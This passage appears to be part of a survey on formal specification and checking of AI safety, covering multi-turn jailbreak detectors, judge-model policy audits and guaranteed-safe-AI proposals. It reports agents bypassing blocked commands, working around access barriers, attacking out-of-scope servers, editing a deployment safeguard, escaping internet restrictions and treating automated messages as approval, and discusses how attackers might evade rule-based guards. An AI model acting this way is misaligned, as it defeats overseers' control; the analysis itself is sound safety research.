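The comparison with the guard models is uneven. Each guard classified every turn separately, and the researchers counted a conversation as flagged if the guard flagged any turn. They did this because it matches how the guards normally work. But a guard that receives only one turn cannot detect a violation that depends entirely on the order of events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must check a policy before it pays a refund. Each action is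 legitimate on its own, so a guard that examines single actions "by construction" misses a refund paid before the check.

This handicap does not explain most of SpecGuard's lead over the guard models. With only the four same-turn rules, SpecGuard still reached F1 scores of 0.975, 0.899 and 0.877 on the three test sets, far above the guard models, although one of those rules, Rule 2, does use a fact about the conversation's history. Adding the six cross-turn rules helped, catching 25, 172 and 184 more violations with 1, 14 and 5 more false alarms. Most of the lead may come from text patterns that suit these conversations well.

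A closer rival is SafeDream, a detector that follows a conversation across turns. Its F1 score on SafeDialBench was 0.901, compared with SpecGuard's average of 0.962 across the two languages. On SafeMTData, SafeDream scored 0.904 and SpecGuard scored 0.939. The comparison is approximate because the researchers took SafeDream's scores from its own paper, where the test conditions may have differed.

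Li, Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who adapts each message to the model's previous replies. But their test used existing conversations, and they report no test against attackers who know the rules. They acknowledge that the published rules could help people evade SpecGuard, but argue that openness mainly benefits defenders, who can revise the rules as attacks change.

An attacker who has the rules could try to space out requests or look for wording that the patterns don't recognise. When SpecGuard withholds a reply in live use, it leaves its stored record of the conversation unchanged, so the user can try again from the same point unless the operator adds a penalty. High recall on old attacks doesn't show how long SpecGuard would withstand such attempts.

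### False alarms in ordinary use

More than half of the conversations in the English test set contain a violation. At 96.9% recall and a 10.7% false-positive rate, SpecGuard raised about 1,943 correct alarms and 175 false ones, so 92% of its alarms were correct.

Violations are probably much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains one, and the rates stay the same. Among 100,000 conversations:

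- 100 contain a violation, and SpecGuard flags about 97 of them.
- 99,900 do not, and SpecGuard flags 10.7% of them, or about 10,689.

Only 97 of 10,786 alarms (about 0.9%) are correct, so a reviewer would read about 110 flagged conversations to find one violation. In live use, SpecGuard would withhold a reply in about one in nine harmless conversations. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

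The detectors' ranking can change too. Under the same assumptions, WildGuard would flag 49 of the 100 violations and raise about 899 false alarms, so about 5% of its alarms would be correct. It would miss about half the violations, but a small team could review its alarms more easily.

The false-positive rate in ordinary use is probably lower than 10.7%, because the harmless conversations in a safety benchmark are likely to involve sensitive subjects more often than everyday conversations. With the rates measured on the Chinese test set, 3.4% of alarms would be correct. An operator would have to measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic before deciding whether to block replies automatically.

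None of the ten rules limits false alarms. *SoK* points out that ordinary temporal logic cannot directly limit how often false alarms occur over a period, because it works with yes-or-no facts and cannot calculate rates.

### What the theorem covers

Li, Chen and colleagues prove that each rule's automaton reports a violation for a finite sequence of facts exactly when the sequence satisfies the rule's formula. The proof is short because each automaton has only two or three states. They also show that a reported violation remains valid however the conversation continues.

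The theorem takes the facts as given. SpecGuard extracts them using 52 text matchers, which search Chinese and English text for words, phrases and structures such as numbered steps. Six more connect evidence across turns. If a reply describes a harmful procedure in wording that none of the matchers recognises, SpecGuard wrongly records no procedural detail, and the automaton finds no violation even though it checks the record correctly.

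The researchers state this limit. They write that missing and false facts "are evaluated separately", but they report accuracy only for whole conversations, not for individual facts. Those results include the matchers' errors, so the matchers must work well on these test sets. But without figures for each fact, developers can't tell which one would fail first on different conversations.

Each alarm comes with the rule, the turns and the text that triggered it, so a reviewer can quickly find the cause of a false alarm. In a test with 5,000 randomly generated sequences of facts, the researchers successfully replayed all 1,652 of these explanations. A successful replay doesn't show that the facts were right, since incorrect facts replay just as reliably.

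Other systems have the same division. The central theorem of *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks the actions of tool-using agents, holds for any interpretation of the basic facts, including a wrong one. The guarantee for erase-and-check also holds for any filter, however inaccurate.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) uses eight hand-written rules to judge whether a model's refusal or answer was appropriate. A solver confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case. A language model supplies the facts to which the rules are applied. The researchers compared these facts with the majority view of six people on 200 prompts and reported separate figures for each fact.

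The model agreed with people in 94% of the usable cases on whether "the user asks for a specific method", but in only 76% on whether "the user asks for actionable steps". All 43 errors on the second fact were false positives. In eight cases, all about self-harm, the model refused or gave supportive advice instead of supplying any facts. These figures don't apply to SpecGuard's text patterns, but they show that a logically consistent set of rules can depend on unreliable facts.

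### Generalising from a counterexample

A successful jailbreak is a counterexample to the refusal invariant. Developers can retrain the model on it, as Seshia and colleagues recommend. They can also change the system's next action or write a new property that covers similar attacks.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an AI agent's plan before the agent carries it out. One of its policies requires human approval for disconnecting a computer from the network. A verifier searches every path through the plan. If a path disconnects the computer without approval, the verifier returns that path as a counterexample. CaMeLoT then describes the problem in plain language and asks the agent's language model to repair the plan. It keeps the policy fixed and repeats the check until the plan passes or the permitted number of repairs runs out.

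CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in a test where each plan broke a different policy. A simplified version of the older system it extends, which checks each action separately, caught one. The facts are easier to establish about a plan than about a conversation, because a plan is a short program that either contains a command to disconnect the computer or doesn't. Nikolaou and colleagues used a language model to infer the agent's required actions from the user's request, and it got them exactly right for 85 of 97 tasks.

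SpecGuard introduces new properties. Writing these is harder, because many different rules would exclude the same counterexample. If a rule forbade only the exact messages in the conversation about the email account, an attacker could evade it by changing a word. A rule against all detailed answers after any mention of an email account would deny help to people who have forgotten their own passwords. Rule 5 lies between these extremes, but the counterexample alone doesn't determine it. Finding the right level of generality also requires harmless conversations that resemble the attack, which is the purpose of SpecGuard's third admission test.

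Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a future version could use each match to rewrite the reply and then check it again. Repeating this until no rule matched could produce a harmless reply, but it could also produce a harmful one that the text patterns don't detect.

### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Rules based on known jailbreaks give little assurance against unknown ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from how much work it takes to get past a model's safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. This one relies on red-teaming, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave but cannot verify that all of them have been found.

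They describe the procedure for a hypothetical developer:

1. Experts on a particular danger write a set of harmful requests that represents what a malicious user would need.
2. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to these requests. The developer records how many answers each person obtains and how long it takes.
3. The developer adds time for obstacles tested separately, such as banned accounts, and extends the results into a curve.
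4. A second calculation combines this curve with estimates of how long a harmful project takes and how much time people with little expertise would spend on it. The result is an estimate of how much the model raises the risk.

Suppose a harmful project takes someone 300 hours without the model and 200 hours with an unprotected version of it. If getting past the safeguards takes another 150 hours, the total rises to 350 hours and the model saves no time. If a published method then cuts those 150 hours to 10, the total falls to 210 hours and most of the protection is gone.

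The developer therefore continues red-teaming after release and commits to act before the estimated risk exceeds the limit. In the example, Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary. The argument also assumes that the requests are representative, that the red-teamers are more capable on average than the people they stand in for, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Some other inputs are expert judgements.

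This approach doesn't require a formula for every forbidden conversation, and it can account for a previously undescribed attack if the red team finds it. It estimates risk but doesn't guarantee that any particular conversation will be safe. A developer could also use it to run the test that SpecGuard's evaluation lacks, by giving red-teamers the ten rules and measuring how many hours they need to obtain each harmful answer while SpecGuard is running.

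## Written behaviour policies and what can be checked in them

Li, Chen and colleagues based some of SpecGuard's rules on safety policies. Companies that develop language models write such policies, and the best-known ones cover far more than jailbreaks. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are published documents that describe in ordinary English how a model should behave, and each company uses its own in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of the company's flagship model, describes teaching the model the Model Spec through a large set of examples that apply its principles to real situations.

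*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines how well models follow such documents. It uses the Model Spec of April 2025 and Anthropic's constitution of 2023, both of which now have newer versions. The Model Spec contains detailed statements with examples of good and bad replies. The constitution is a list of short principles, and several are instructions to choose the least harmful or most ethical response. Checking these principles requires comparing responses, just as checking monotonicity requires comparing outputs of the braking network.

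A published policy does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. In April 2025, an OpenAI update caused GPT-4o to flatter users more, contrary to the Model Spec. The company blamed how it had weighted different feedback signals in training.

### Three statements as formulas

The April 2025 Model Spec contains a statement about the form of refusals. A refusal should typically be one sentence, with a brief apology and a brief statement that the model can't comply. It should never be preachy, and some risky situations call for a longer reply. With x for the request and y for the reply, a first attempt at a formula is

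refusal(x, y) ∧ ¬ risky(x) ⇒ sentences(y) ≤ 1

A program can count sentences, but a 200-word sentence that lectures the user would pass that check. Whoever writes the formula could add a 25-word limit, but the policy gives no such number. The word "typically" also makes the rule one about frequency, such as "at least 95% of refusals", and the policy gives no figure for that either. Deciding whether the reply is a refusal and whether the situation is risky also takes judgement.

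A statement about content might forbid actionable help with making one particular poison. This restriction applies to the reply whatever the user asked, so it doesn't require a defined set of harmful requests, as a refusal invariant does. A program can search replies for the ingredients' names, but a news report about a poisoning may contain all of them, and instructions can avoid them by using phrases such as "the second powder".

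Some content rules also depend on the user. OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay with users who are known or predicted to be under 18:

predicted minor(u) ⇒ ¬ romantic roleplay(y)

The precondition has to use the predicted age because the software can't observe the user's real age. If the system predicts that a sixteen-year-old is an adult, no reply to that user can violate the property.

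A statement about conduct might require an agent to stay within the task it received:

G [ the agent performs action a ⇒ a is authorised ]

If "authorised" means that the action is on a list, software can check this before the action takes effect, but if it means that the user would have agreed, the software has nothing to look up.

| Statement | A program can compute | A judge model has to decide | No agreed test |
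|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal is short | Number of sentences and words | Whether the reply is a refusal; whether it is preachy | Which situations justify a longer refusal |
| No actionable help with a named harm | Whether listed words appear | Whether the reply would help someone cause the harm | How much detail is too much if textbooks contain it |
| The agent stays within its task | Whether an action is on a list | Whether an action was a reasonable step in the task | What the user authorised where the instructions are silent |

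### An audit with judge models

The third column of the table explains why researchers use judge models, which are language models that read a rule and a reply and decide whether the reply complies. Ahmed and colleagues built their audit on them:

1. GPT-4.1 reads a statement from a policy and invents situations that would test it. For a statement that the model should be "rationally optimistic", one situation is a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement.
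2. GPT-4.1 writes prompts for each situation and answers them, and a judge, also GPT-4.1, rates the results from 1 to 5. Over three rounds, these ratings guide the search for further prompts.
3. The researchers keep 20 prompts per statement and check a small random sample by hand.
4. Sixteen models from six companies answer the prompts. Three judge models then decide, yes or no, whether each reply complies with the statement.

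The main measure is three-way consistency, the share of a company's replies that its own model rates as complying with its own policy.

| Policy | Statements | Prompts | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution (2023) | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (April 2025) | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google DeepMind's Sparrow rules (2022) | 23 | 460 | 64% |

Ahmed and colleagues present agreement between a company's policy, its model's replies and its own judge as a minimum requirement. If the judge rejects a quarter of the replies, then the model, the judge or the policy has a problem. A high score is weaker evidence, because the model and the judge may make the same error in interpreting a policy statement.

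The scores do not rank the companies, because each company's models were judged against a different policy. DeepMind wrote the Sparrow rules for an earlier research chatbot, so Gemini's low score may only show that Google trained it to follow other rules. The Anthropic and Sparrow documents contain only brief statements, which the researchers expanded and supplemented with their own examples, so the judges applied text that neither company had written. GPT-4.1's answers guided the choice of prompts, so the test may be harder for it than for other models.

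Scores also depended on the judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient and GPT-4.1 the strictest. Two judges' scores for the same model and policy could differ by more than 9 percentage points, more than the 5.7-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Averaging over all three judges gave similar results, with 84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's constitution and 79% for GPT-4.1 on the Model Spec.

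To compare the judges with people, the researchers paid three annotators to label 60 replies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The three pairs of annotators scored 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. Each annotator's average agreement with the judge models was at least as high as with the other annotators, but the highest average was only 0.25.

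Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low kappa values to the large share of compliant replies. If two people each mark 90% of replies as compliant at random, they agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), yet kappa is 0. The annotators may therefore have agreed on most replies. But an audit is supposed to find violations, and the sample provides almost no evidence that people recognise the same ones, so matching the annotators as well as they match each other is a low standard for a judge.

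### When the wording decides the verdict

One test prompt asked for a message that would trick a named marketing manager into entering his details in a fake job application. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 all refused, GPT-4.1 in one short sentence and the other two with long explanations of why the request was wrong. Every judge found that only GPT-4.1's reply complied with the statement on refusal style. Because all three models refused, the difference in verdicts concerns only the form of the refusals.

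In another test, the wording led to a verdict that is hard to defend. A user writes that a friend has swallowed water and is unconscious beside a pool, that nobody else there knows CPR, and that an ambulance is coming. The user asks for detailed steps. All three models gave them, and every judge marked all three replies as violations of the statement on preventing imminent harm.

Under that statement, the model should try to prevent the harm, avoid advice that could injure someone if it is wrong, disclaim expertise, and give only generic advice. The judges objected to the detailed instructions and the insufficient disclaimers. A vaguer reply would probably have passed, although the friend could have died as a result. The researchers conclude that the judges followed the statement's narrow wording and missed its purpose.

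The statement contains two requirements that conflict in this case:

- A: the reply does what it can to prevent the harm.
- B: the reply contains no advice that could injure someone if the user applies it badly.

Chest compressions can injure even when a trained person performs them, so a reply with the steps breaks B, and a reply without them arguably breaks A. If both requirements were written as precise formulas, a solver could show before any training that no reply to this user satisfies both. When they are written in English, someone has to apply them to a case like this one to find the conflict. Here the judges gave priority to B, though no one had told them to.

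The evidence that wording affects verdicts comes from close reading of cases like these two, not from a controlled comparison of wordings. A stronger test would be to rewrite the statement, keep the replies fixed and count how many verdicts change. The question also matters outside audits because developers increasingly use such statements to reward models during training, and a model rewarded by these judges would learn to withhold CPR instructions.

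### Training a model on the rules

*Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns a policy into training data. It samples sets of 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and treats each set as a separate policy.

One language model plans how to elicit a violation of these rules, a second writes the requests, and a third answers them. When a judge finds a violation within five turns, SpecAlign keeps the request and the bad reply. It then gives the same request to the model in training, this time with the rules, and records the answer as the good reply. SpecAlign then trains the model to prefer the good reply. The published algorithm doesn't have the judge check the good reply, so some "good" replies may also break a rule.

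SpecAlign also needs a way to resolve conflicts, and the researchers supply one. They tag each rule and compare the tags in a fixed order, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are equal:

1. Stage: rules about the model's mission come before rules about handling requests, then rules about writing content, then rules about final checks.
2. Direction: absolute prohibitions come before other prohibitions, which come before encouragements.
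3. Exceptions: rules with exceptions come before rules without them.
4. Detail: more detailed rules come before less detailed ones.

Suppose one rule encourages detailed answers and another forbids medical advice. If both concern the writing of content, the prohibition takes precedence, and a user beside a pool who needs CPR instructions doesn't get them. If the first rule is tagged "mission" instead, it takes precedence even over an absolute prohibition about content, because the order ranks rules by stage first. The order is precise enough for a program to apply, but the researchers devised it themselves, and changing a single tag can reverse the result.

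Wang and colleagues trained three open models on ten of these small policies, each with 277 to 720 pairs of replies. The scores below are averages over the ten, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Rule compliance before | Rule compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Every model improved on every policy. The largest gain was for GPT-oss-20B on the eighth policy, from 0.70 to 0.92. The researchers generated separate data for each policy, so a company could repeat the process when it changes its rules, for about 4 cents per pair.

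A model could also comply with a policy more often by refusing more requests, so Wang and colleagues tested for this with FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A higher score means fewer needless refusals, and GPT-oss-20B's score rose from 39% to between 44% and 75%, depending on the policy. All the FalseReject percentages are multiples of 1/59, which suggests that the test used only 59 requests. If so, the smallest gain is three replies. Unless the researchers state otherwise, their judge-based scores came from GPT-4o-mini alone. A consistent error by this judge would affect the scores both before and after training.

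Wang and colleagues acknowledge that small sets of rules only approximate the full document, and that training can't fix gaps or contradictions in a policy. They also warn that a model may reproduce any bias in the rules.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests raised safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported this first, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A second concern was how the model reported its work to users.

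According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra would continue with a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report did not name the evaluations.

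OpenAI has described how it tested the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and probably used similar tests for the newer model. In the first three tests below, both models ran at their highest reasoning setting. The last test used the default instructions for users.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying or bypassing a command that a second model has blocked | 5% | 0% |
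| Warning | Working around an access error or a similar barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Planted target | Attacking a server outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office work | An unintended result, such as an unauthorised purchase | 8.0% | 3.0% |

For the third test, OpenAI took very hard hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer, which was easier to reach, in the surrounding software. A model that attacks this software has gone outside its assigned target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of 55.4%, probably because of a different reasoning setting. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result of zero covers only two planted services and doesn't show that the model would respect every limit. The company later updated some of its alignment tests, so newer figures may differ.

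In each of these tests, the evaluators decided in advance what was out of bounds. This makes it possible to count failures reliably, but it doesn't test whether the model would recognise a limit that nobody had defined. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to testing this when it gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for instance by trying to place malicious code in an unrelated open-source project. After AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, this happened in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

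Most of the violations disappeared once the instructions ruled out attacking strangers' software, even though that is hardly a borderline case. In this case the wording changed the model's behaviour, not only a judge's verdict. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so the first figure may overstate what it would do to real systems.

### Permitted actions

One part of staying in scope does become a formula. Let L be a list of permitted pairs of tools and targets:

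G [ the agent uses tool t on target s ⇒ (t, s) ∈ L ]

Suppose an agent has to repair a failing test, and its written policy allows it only to read and change files in the project folder and to run the tests. A program between the agent and the computer checks each action and blocks any the policy doesn't allow, including any connection to the internet. This check doesn't require analysing the model's weights or intentions, so the guarantee that the agent can take only permitted actions holds for any model.

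Using a program to enforce a written policy works only if every action passes through the program and the program has no gaps. Enforcement can fail even when the rule is clear. In September 2026, according to Mint, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

Rules about approval can work the same way. A payment system can refuse every purchase that the user has not approved with a click. OpenAI instead includes its confirmation policy in the agent's instructions, so compliance depends on the model. In the office tests, including the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. A check in the payment software could prevent the remaining unauthorised transactions, but only if it recognises a purchase. When an agent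 operates a web page with a mouse, the software may receive only a click at some position on the screen.

### What the user authorised

A list of permitted actions doesn't settle the harder cases. To estimate how GPT-6 Astra would behave in use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its staff, and a monitoring model graded the results. In one task, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch (a separate copy of the code). A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to permit an exception and then tried to deploy.

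The monitor flagged this as serious misbehaviour, although the user had asked for exactly this result. A list of permitted tools would probably allow it, because editing scripts is ordinary engineering work. OpenAI could protect this particular script, but the next safeguard may be in a different file. Judging the case requires knowing whether the user wanted the safeguard changed and whether they had the right to waive it. A company's access records might show whether they had that right, but deciding whether they wanted the change requires interpreting the request.

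OpenAI's definition of this severity level refers to behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". This standard can't be written as a formula, so the monitoring model estimates how such a user would react. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs at this level or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could test these estimates by asking the employees whose tasks it replayed whether they would have objected.

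A formal version of "stay within scope" would therefore need several things that the English phrase leaves out:

- a description of every action in terms that the software can observe
- a record of what the user has permitted, for which targets and for how long
- a rule for actions that the record doesn't mention, such as "ask first"
- a definition of who can give permission, and through which channel

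AISI's tests show why the last of these matters. GPT-6 Astra often asked the user before certain actions (81%), but it sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of its reasoning, it recognised that these messages were automated. They would not count as approval if approval could come only through a button that the user controls.

An agent that stops at the first obstacle satisfies all of these rules. Jain described this trade-off when explaining the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than earlier models at avoiding "laziness" but worse at staying in scope. A specification would need a second property to exclude the idle agent:

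an authorised way to finish the task exists ⇒ F [ the task is finished ]

In OpenAI's office tests, every task has a safe route to completion, so an agent that gives up has failed. In the hacking exercises, some tasks may be impossible, so giving up can be correct. GPT-6 Astra solved 1.3% of the exercises by legitimate means. For most real tasks, nobody knows beforehand whether an authorised route exists, so an evaluator who sees an agent stop can't tell whether it gave up too early or was right to stop.

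## A proposal to specify harm over a model of the world

Whether an agent's action does harm often depends on what happens after it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) therefore propose closed-loop properties, which are defined over the consequences of an AI system's outputs. Bak and Tran studied such a property for two aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the idea to systems that affect people, ecosystems and the economy. Their paper is a position paper and reports no experiments.

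### The three components

The approach, which they call "guaranteed safe AI", needs three things:

- a world model, which describes what may happen in the world after each output of the AI system
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which of these effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not

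In the formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because people can't put a probability on every uncertainty. The specification gives each pair of AI system and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no violation occurs. The verifier calculates or estimates this value, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. The researchers write that, ideally, society would decide through collective deliberation how much risk to permit.

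### A limit on a pollutant

Suppose an AI system controls how much waste water a factory releases into a pond. The engineers want to protect the fish and write

G [ c ≤ 10 ]

where c is the average concentration of a pollutant in milligrams per litre. Their world model describes how it changes from one hour to the next:

c(t + 1) = 0.8·c(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Each hour, fresh water flushes out a fifth of the pollutant. The factory adds u, which the AI system chooses, and other sources add w, which lies between 0 and 0.4. The engineers don't know how likely each value of w is, so the verifier has to assume the worst one.

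A simple program between the AI system and the valve limits u to 1.5. If the concentration is at most 10 now, it is at most 8 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 9.9 an hour later. The same reasoning applies to every later hour, so a pond that starts at 10 or less never exceeds 10. As with a list of permitted actions, the proof holds whatever the AI system chooses.

The numbers 0.8 and 0.4 come from the model. If a drought halves the flow of fresh water, 90% of the pollutant stays in the pond each hour. A pond that starts at 5 mg/L can then exceed the limit in the fifth hour, although the proof contains no mistake.

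The limit of 10 mg/L comes from the formula, so if young fish die at 6 mg/L, they can die even if the model is perfect. The formula also limits only an average, so the concentration beside the outlet may be far above 10 mg/L. The engineers can't simply add a limit for that spot, because a specification can refer only to quantities that the world model represents.

Measurements can reveal the first kind of error in time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the world still behaves as the model predicts, and switching to a trustworthy backup system if it doesn't. Starting from 5 mg/L, the model allows at most 5.9 mg/L after one hour, while the pond in the drought can reach 6.4 mg/L. A monitor could therefore stop the release four hours before the concentration exceeds the limit. But it would never raise an alarm about the young fish, because the concentration would behave exactly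 as predicted.

The researchers also give a simple way to include doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each of n steps, a property proved in the model holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1% per hour, this gives 97.6% for one day but only 0.02% for a year. At 0.02%, the proof no longer provides any useful assurance, though this doesn't mean that the fish will probably die. To guarantee 99% for a year, the model could be wrong in only about one hour per century on average. The engineers have to estimate ε from experience with the pond, because the proof can't supply it.

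### A general definition of harm

A limit on one pollutant covers one kind of harm. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues outline a general definition, based on earlier work by Beckers and others. It assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility, which represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if two conditions hold:

1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
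2. A different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose healthy fish have a utility of 1, losing some fish has a utility of 0.6, and the default utility is 0.9. The factory's release causes harm if it kills some fish that would otherwise have lived, but not if a spill upstream would have killed the same fish anyway. With a default of 0.5, the release causes no harm in either case, so someone still has to choose the default, just as someone has to choose the distance in the braking property.

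The simple version also fails when two factories each release enough to kill the fish. Neither factory causes harm by this test, because the other's release would have killed the fish anyway. The researchers note that the full definition of causation is more complicated. They call the definition of harm only a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

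### The ladder of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column adds the assumptions each one depends on.

| Level | Where the specification comes from | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is none | Training alone makes the system safe |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | The judges recognise the harm and see the cases that matter |
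| 2 | People write it in ordinary language and a black-box AI system interprets it | The AI system reads the words as people meant them |
| 3 | People write formulas for limited properties | These properties cover the important harms |
| 4 | People write a formula in which neural networks recognise some concepts | The networks also recognise them in unfamiliar situations |
| 5 | AI systems write the parts and people check all of them | The checkers find the errors, including errors in how parts combine |
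| 6 | People write formulas for comprehensive properties | Someone can express broad harms precisely |
| 7 | The specification contains everything people might want in any context | People's wishes are consistent and someone can state them all |

The pond's limit and the ten properties for ACAS Xu are at level 3. A written policy that a judge model interprets is at level 2, and the stop-sign property of Xie and colleagues is at level 4.

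Another option is to learn a specification from people's choices. Researchers usually represent what people want as a reward function, which scores outcomes, and infer it from behaviour. But the same behaviour often fits several reward functions. If an operator has always kept the pond below 4 mg/L, the records fit limits of 5 and 10 mg/L equally well, and more records of the same kind won't help to identify the right one. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the results depend heavily on assumptions about how people choose, and that people usually can't interpret the learned function.

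A powerful AI system may also exploit any difference between a formula and its purpose. If the formula refers to a sensor reading, the system can satisfy it by releasing the waste far from the sensor. The researchers therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to go further. "At most 10" meets this condition, but a system pursuing "as low as possible" would always have a reason to go further, and might close the factory or divert a river.

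### Proofs down to the hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make a related and stronger case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue even an AI system far more intelligent than people can't do what is provably impossible. They want devices throughout the economy to operate only with a proof of safety. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus and spread it with drones. The design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof, so the plan could fail at any stage.

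Dalrymple and colleagues would extend their proofs to the hardware, because attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of chips. Engineers would start with simple sensors, memory and processors, each with a proof based on physics and a way to reveal tampering, and then combine them into larger systems. For the pond, this would provide assurance that the valve obeys the limit of 1.5, but it wouldn't help anyone choose the limit of 10.

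Tegmark and Omohundro also propose replacing neural networks with ordinary programs that people can verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives the small example of a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its algorithm as Python code, and the researchers proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities across all tasks, should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds. The addition example is encouraging for verification, but it didn't require anyone to work out a new specification, because people already agree on what addition is.

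### Is the physical world too complex to model?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the most serious dangers are physical. The engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a formal tool to check its onboard computer for design errors, but they proved nothing about the landing. An analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails to software faults, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

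Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. Dickson argues that this would require simulating years of a new virus's effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has roughly 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critic estimates that such proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

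A comment published with Dickson's post replies that the proposal was much narrower. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in fact contains two proposals. One is a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens:

s ∈ L ⇒ the machine rejects s

where s is a DNA sequence and L a list of forbidden ones. The other is the risk check that Dickson criticises:

s can harm people ⇒ the machine rejects s

The first formula only requires comparing sequences, so engineers could prove it without simulating a body. But it doesn't cover a new pathogen missing from the list, just as a proof for 520 harmful prompts doesn't cover other prompts. The second formula would cover new pathogens, but Dickson's objection applies to it.

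Dalrymple and colleagues also defend modelling in general. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false.

Their third argument is that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans. This argument is weaker, because a safety proof has to cover every plan that might work, whereas an attacker needs to predict only that one will. The AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't inspect.

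The two sides' disagreement is partly about the word "guarantee". Dickson would find the claims much more reasonable if they concerned rough estimates of failure rates. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm when a proof can't be obtained, although Tegmark and Omohundro hope for strict proofs.

### Missing measurements and cautious limits

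Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. Dickson points to a map of one millionth of a human brain that Google researchers completed in 2024. The map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and a specification about harm to people might depend on that level of detail.

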